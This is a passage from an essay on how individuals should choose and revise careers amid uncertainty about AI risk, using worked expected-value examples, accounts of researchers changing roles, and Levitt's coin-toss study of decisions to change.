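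Diminishing returns change this, as they do for a large funder choosing among causes. Suppose the second half of a society's effort in any one area does only half as much good as the first. Putting everything into beneficial technology is worth 1.1 + 0.55 = 1.65, while dividing the effort equally between beneficial technology and safety is worth 1.1 + 0.8 = 1.9. In this case, a society should split its effort even if it trusts its credences completely.

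Diminishing returns give one person little reason to divide their time, just as they give a small donor little reason to divide a gift. Splitting one career also does little to protect the world from a mistake, because almost all the effort comes from other people. One person's choice should therefore depend on how those people have already divided their effort. If 100 workers ignored one another and each applied minimax regret as though choosing for everyone, they would all go into safety, and the largest regret would be 4 instead of 2.8.

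Splitting makes sense for an individual when a little effort in a second area does an unusual amount of good. A biologist who works full-time on vaccines might spend one afternoon a month checking whether a laboratory's tests for dangerous biological advice are realistic. The laboratory may have nobody else who can do it, and the vaccine work loses very little. Unlike most individuals, a donor who supplies most of the money in a small field changes the returns by their choices, so they should divide their money much as a society would.

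## How long to deliberate, and why personal priorities shift

Someone who spends a year comparing careers has one less year to work in the one they choose, but the comparison is worthwhile if it is likely enough to lead to a better choice. *Analysis paralysis* is deliberation that continues after its expected benefit no longer justifies the delay. Three years of thought may therefore be reasonable, but even another week is too long if nothing the person could learn in it would change the decision.

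### What better information is worth

The payoffs in the invented example give a limit. Beneficial technology is worth 2.2 and safety work 1.6 with credences of 20% in world A, where the risk from AI is high but reducible, 60% in world B, where AI is safe by default, and 20% in world C, where a small group gains power.

Suppose some research would give the person a signal about which world they are in. If A is true, the signal points to A 70% of the time. If A is false, it still points to A 30% of the time. The chance that it points to A is:

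$$0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.3=0.38$$

Cases in which A is true make up 0.14 of that 0.38, so a signal pointing to A raises the credence in A from 20% to about 37%. Safety work is then worth about 3.37 and becomes the best option. If the signal points away from A, the credence falls to about 10%, and beneficial technology is still best, at about 2.10. The expected value of getting the signal and then choosing is:

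$$0.38\times 3.37+0.62\times 2.10\approx 2.58$$

If the research takes a share *f* of the person's working time, the rest is worth (1 − *f*) × 2.58. This is more than 2.2 as long as *f* is below about 15%, which is nearly three years of a 20-year career. For someone who expects AI to take over their work in five years, the limit is nine months. These are upper limits because a person who spends that long on the research gains nothing overall.

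The limit depends heavily on how reliable the signal is:

| How often the signal is right | Expected value with the signal | Limit in 20 years | Limit in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.20 | None | None |
| 60% | 2.24 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 70% | 2.58 | 2.9 years | 9 months |
| 80% | 2.92 | 4.9 years | 15 months |
| 90% | 3.26 | 6.5 years | 20 months |

A signal that is right less than about 59% of the time has no value here, because beneficial technology remains the best choice whatever the signal shows. Trusting a bad source is worse than ignoring it. If the person believed a source was right 70% of the time when it was no better than a coin toss, they would choose safety work half the time for no good reason, and their expected value would fall to 1.9.

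The same arithmetic shows when to stop deliberating. After one result pointing away from A, one more signal of the same quality can't change the choice, because even a result pointing to A would only bring the credence back to 20%. Changing the choice would take two results in a row pointing to A, and the chance of that is about 13%.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the person does no useful work while deliberating, that a year of work is equally valuable whenever it comes, and that nothing is lost by changing direction. If early safety work is worth more than later work, the limit is lower. But most people can think about their careers while working. Someone already in beneficial technology who spent a tenth of their working time on the research could continue for more than 12 of the 20 years before it stopped being worthwhile.

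### A director who changed course

Jesse Clifton (2025), a co-author of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk after five years because of doubts that more research had strengthened. For six years, he had considered preventing futures with vast suffering the most important thing in the world. Over about a year, he became convinced that nobody can tell whether attempts to prevent such futures reduce or increase suffering in expectation. He thought the same might be true of attempts to increase total welfare. The charity's other conceptual researchers, including DiGiovanni, had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, and Clifton decided that it no longer made sense for him to lead the charity.

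Clifton planned to divide his time between helping the charity's new leaders and working for Polaris Ventures, a funder, where he would lead grants for animal welfare and help with grants related to AI. Polaris had not accepted his argument, but was starting some small animal welfare grants to spread its money among worldviews. Clifton thought that animal welfare work fitted his overall moral views better than his previous work, but he wasn't confident that it avoided the same objection. His doubt is reasonable, since better conditions for hens also have distant consequences that nobody can trace. A commenter on his announcement suggested counting only effects in the first 100 years or so, because later ones are negligible. That would answer the objection to animal welfare work, but it assumes an answer to the question that troubled Clifton.

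Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, who took over, agreed that long-run effects are hard to predict and that they were probably unaware of many important considerations. They still believed the charity's work should continue, and saw the objections as a reason to improve its strategy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), the charity later began developing tools to identify which projects reduce the risk of vast suffering and when to use them. In their statement, Cook and Taylor explain why they stayed, but they don't argue that the expected effect of the work is positive.

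Taylor left for Forethought at the end of August 2025. She expected to do more good by working on other ways to improve the long-term future, largely because her ethical views differed from the charity's. Cook remained in charge.

### Nearly even odds

Holden Karnofsky accepts much of the same uncertainty but still works on AI. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In a July 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host asked whether people could be about 60% confident that a safety project would help, or only 51%. Karnofsky thought that for effects on the whole future the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 forum post, reports this as a 49% chance that his actions make things worse. He gave no such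 figure, and his interviewer thought that most safety work would probably make no difference.

Karnofsky said alignment research could do harm, for example by drawing people away from a better approach, making them feel safe too soon, or helping a small group control AI and seize power. He was more confident about smaller goals, and thought 60% confidence might be reasonable for those.

He also thought that doubling all safety work would have better odds than one person's project. Suppose each worker has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. If 1,100 people, about the size of the field in the 2025 count, succeed or fail independently, the chance that they do more good than harm overall is about 75%. With 10,000 people, it is about 98%. But if everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption, adding people doesn't improve the odds.

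### Personal fit

*Personal fit* means how well someone is likely to do in a job, which depends on their skills and whether they enjoy it. Karnofsky advises people to find several options that could each be the best, then choose the one that suits them and gives them energy. He thinks estimates of impact eventually become so unreliable that they add little to what people know about where they will thrive.

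A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the jobs on a shortlist typically differ from the average in true value by a factor of two, but estimates of that value are typically wrong by a factor of ten. Most of any apparent difference is then error. Under standard statistical assumptions, a job that looks ten times as valuable as another is probably only about 1.2 times as valuable. Someone who would be 50% more productive in the job that looks less valuable should therefore take it.

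The advice works only for options that remain after an honest comparison. If the estimates were typically wrong by only a factor of two, the same tenfold difference between them would mean the higher-rated job was probably about three times as valuable, and a 50% gain in productivity would not make up for that. Enjoying a job is also no evidence that it helps anyone.

Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to whole causes. He thinks AI is probably the most important, but not by several orders of magnitude, because so much of the work might backfire. He therefore thinks someone who would be miserable in AI and happy in another cause should give their happiness a lot of weight. People once told him that building GiveWell made no sense if he understood what was coming in AI, but he believes its success later helped AI safety. He has an interest in some of these conclusions because he works for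 Anthropic and his wife is its president. His encouragement to apply for AI jobs might serve that interest, although his admission that his own work might do harm doesn't.

### Reasons for changing, and mere explanations

Some common causes of a change in priorities are also reasons to think the new choice is better, while others only explain why the person changed.

New evidence is a reason to change priorities. For example, a safety researcher might learn that automated researchers now do the same work for a fraction of the cost, which makes the researcher's own job less valuable.

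Adopting a different decision rule can also be a reason to change priorities. In the invented example, maximin favours work outside AI and minimax regret favours safety work. Clifton's change was mostly of this kind. In his announcement, he reports a new view of what people must know before they can call an action good in expectation, but no discovery about AI. Such a change is justified if the argument for the new rule is sound and the person would follow the rule whichever job it favoured, rather than picking it because it permits the job they already want.

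Applying a rule consistently is hard. In *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, someone who had worked in the field for two years argues that nobody knows whether the work does good, and recommends spreading effort among causes. A reader replied that this advice makes sense only for someone who thinks safety work is at least slightly good in expectation, because a person with no idea whether a cause helps or harms has no reason to give it any effort. The writer admitted to wavering between the two positions, and then leaned towards goals with more predictable effects, such as caring for family or local animals.

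When two options are nearly tied, a small change in belief can lead to a large change in behaviour. In the invented example, someone whose credence in A rises from 25% to 27% should switch from beneficial technology to safety work. The evidence behind that increase may be a real but weak reason to switch. Switching would raise the value of the person's work only from 2.2 to 2.3. But if retraining took one of their 20 remaining years, they would do slightly less good overall by switching than by staying.

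More research can be worthwhile even when two options are nearly tied. When world A has a 26% probability, safety work and beneficial technology have the same expected value, but their payoffs in world A are 10 and 3. A signal that is right 70% of the time would then be worth up to a quarter of the person's working time. Two similar jobs at safety organisations may also be tied, but if their payoffs are almost the same in every world, the person might as well choose by personal fit.

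Many people change priorities because they want relief, but that wish isn't evidence about which work does the most good. Someone who stops thinking about extinction every day may feel much better even if the risk and the value of safety work haven't changed. Relief can still matter as part of personal fit, because exhausted people work badly and their own wellbeing matters too.

A wish for visible results can also shift a person's priorities. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* warns of "hidden failure", in which a project has users, citations and funding but achieves nothing or does harm. Moving to work with measurable results is sensible if the person will use the measurements to correct mistakes. If they only want reassurance, work with countable results, such as distributing bed nets, may satisfy them even if it isn't the better choice.

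A person's values can also change, or turn out to differ from an employer's, as Taylor's did. Either is a reason to choose differently, because it changes the payoffs even if the evidence and the decision rule stay the same.

### An experiment with coin tosses

People who can't decide often do nothing. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) tested whether this serves them well by inviting people with a difficult decision to let a coin toss on a website settle it. Over about a year from January 2013, they made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about whether to quit a job. Heads usually meant making a change and tails meant not making one. Levitt surveyed the participants two and six months later, and also surveyed friends or relatives some of them had named.

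In the published version, *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt reports that after two months only half of the participants assigned a change by the coin toss had made it, while three quarters of those assigned no change had complied. After six months, about 60% of each group had followed the coin. Much of the early inaction was therefore delay. A four-month delay takes up less than 2% of a 20-year career, but almost 7% of a five-year one.

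People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months than people who didn't, on what the working paper describes as a 1-to-10 scale. That doesn't show that changing made them happier, because the two groups differed in other ways. Levitt therefore compared people by the result of their coin toss, which was random. For important decisions, people whose coin favoured change were about 0.24 points happier on average than the rest. But that result made people only about 11 percentage points more likely to change. If the coin affected happiness only by altering what people did, the changes it caused must have added an average of about 0.24/0.11, or 2.2 points each.

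| Decision, after six months | Rise in the chance of changing | Effect of changing on happiness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important decisions | 11 points | +2.2 | 0.7 |
| Quitting a job | 7 points | +5.2 | 2.3 |
| Going back to school | 13 points | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Starting a business | 8 points | +5.3 | 5.7 |

The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so quitting a job could have raised happiness by anything from less than one point to more than nine. After six months, about 900 people answered the question about quitting, and only about 30 of them had acted differently because of the coin. The published version also describes a seven-point happiness scale, which makes the size of the effect even harder to interpret.

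The participants were also unusual, in that most had heard of the experiment through Levitt's popular work and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Those who followed the coin were more likely to answer the surveys, and Levitt thinks this could account for a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. He found no sign that happy people were especially likely to answer if their coin had come up heads, which would have distorted the main result.

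In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide. His experiment gives some support to this advice for people thinking of leaving a job they may dislike. It is much weaker evidence about which cause to work on, because Levitt measured people's own happiness and not the good they did for others. The six-month follow-up is also too short to judge a move that requires years of training, and the estimated effect of returning to education was zero. Someone torn between alignment and medicine who always followed the advice could keep switching between them indefinitely.

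### Procedures for deciding

A deadline keeps deliberation from using up the working years it is meant to improve. The calculation above gives the longest period worth considering, but a sensible deadline is much earlier. Someone with 20 working years left who can get a 70% signal in six months should allow about six months, not three years. At the deadline, they can choose the best option on the evidence they have and reconsider only if something important changes.

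Telling a friend about the deadline may help less than people hope. For minor decisions in Levitt's experiment, getting heads on the coin toss raised the chance of a change by 44 percentage points among people who had named a friend or relative for the surveys, and by 31 points among the rest. For important decisions, the increases after two months were 12 and 11 points. People chose whether to name someone, so even the larger difference may only show that those who did were more committed from the start.

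Cheap trials can reveal personal fit, which is hard to learn from reading. Suppose someone has a one in four chance of being twice as productive in safety work as they expect, and otherwise would be only two thirds as productive. Their average expected value in safety work is still 1.6, so without a trial they should choose beneficial technology at 2.2. If a three-month trial showed which was true, they could take up safety work only in the good case, where it is worth 3.2:

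$$0.25\times 3.2+0.75\times 2.2=2.45$$

A three-month trial takes about 1% of 20 years, so it is easily worth the time, and it would be even if the person had only five years left. But the trial shows how well someone does the work, not whether the work makes the future better.

Stating in advance what would justify a change makes it harder to reinterpret bad news. A safety researcher might decide to leave if no laboratory has adopted the team's methods after two years, or if independent tests show that the methods fail on stronger models. Using both conditions helps catch hidden failures, since a laboratory can adopt a method that doesn't work. Nobody can write a similar condition for effects over thousands of years, so this procedure wouldn't have resolved Clifton's doubts.

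The conditions should also include a margin, so that near-ties don't cause repeated moves. If a person has *N* working years left and retraining takes *k* of them, the new job must be worth more than *N*/(*N* − *k*) times as much per year as the old one. For one year of retraining, that means 5% more with 20 years left and 25% more with five.

Taking reversible steps first limits the harm from a mistake. Clifton initially kept a part-time role at his old organisation, and Taylor took her post on an interim basis, with four months to explore other options before deciding on a longer commitment. People can also take unpaid leave, or do a small project for a new employer before resigning. Such steps are harmful if they keep someone from concentrating long enough to become good at anything. Waiting can also be irreversible. Someone who expects safety work to be most useful in the next two or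 three years may lose the chance to do it then by delaying for a year.
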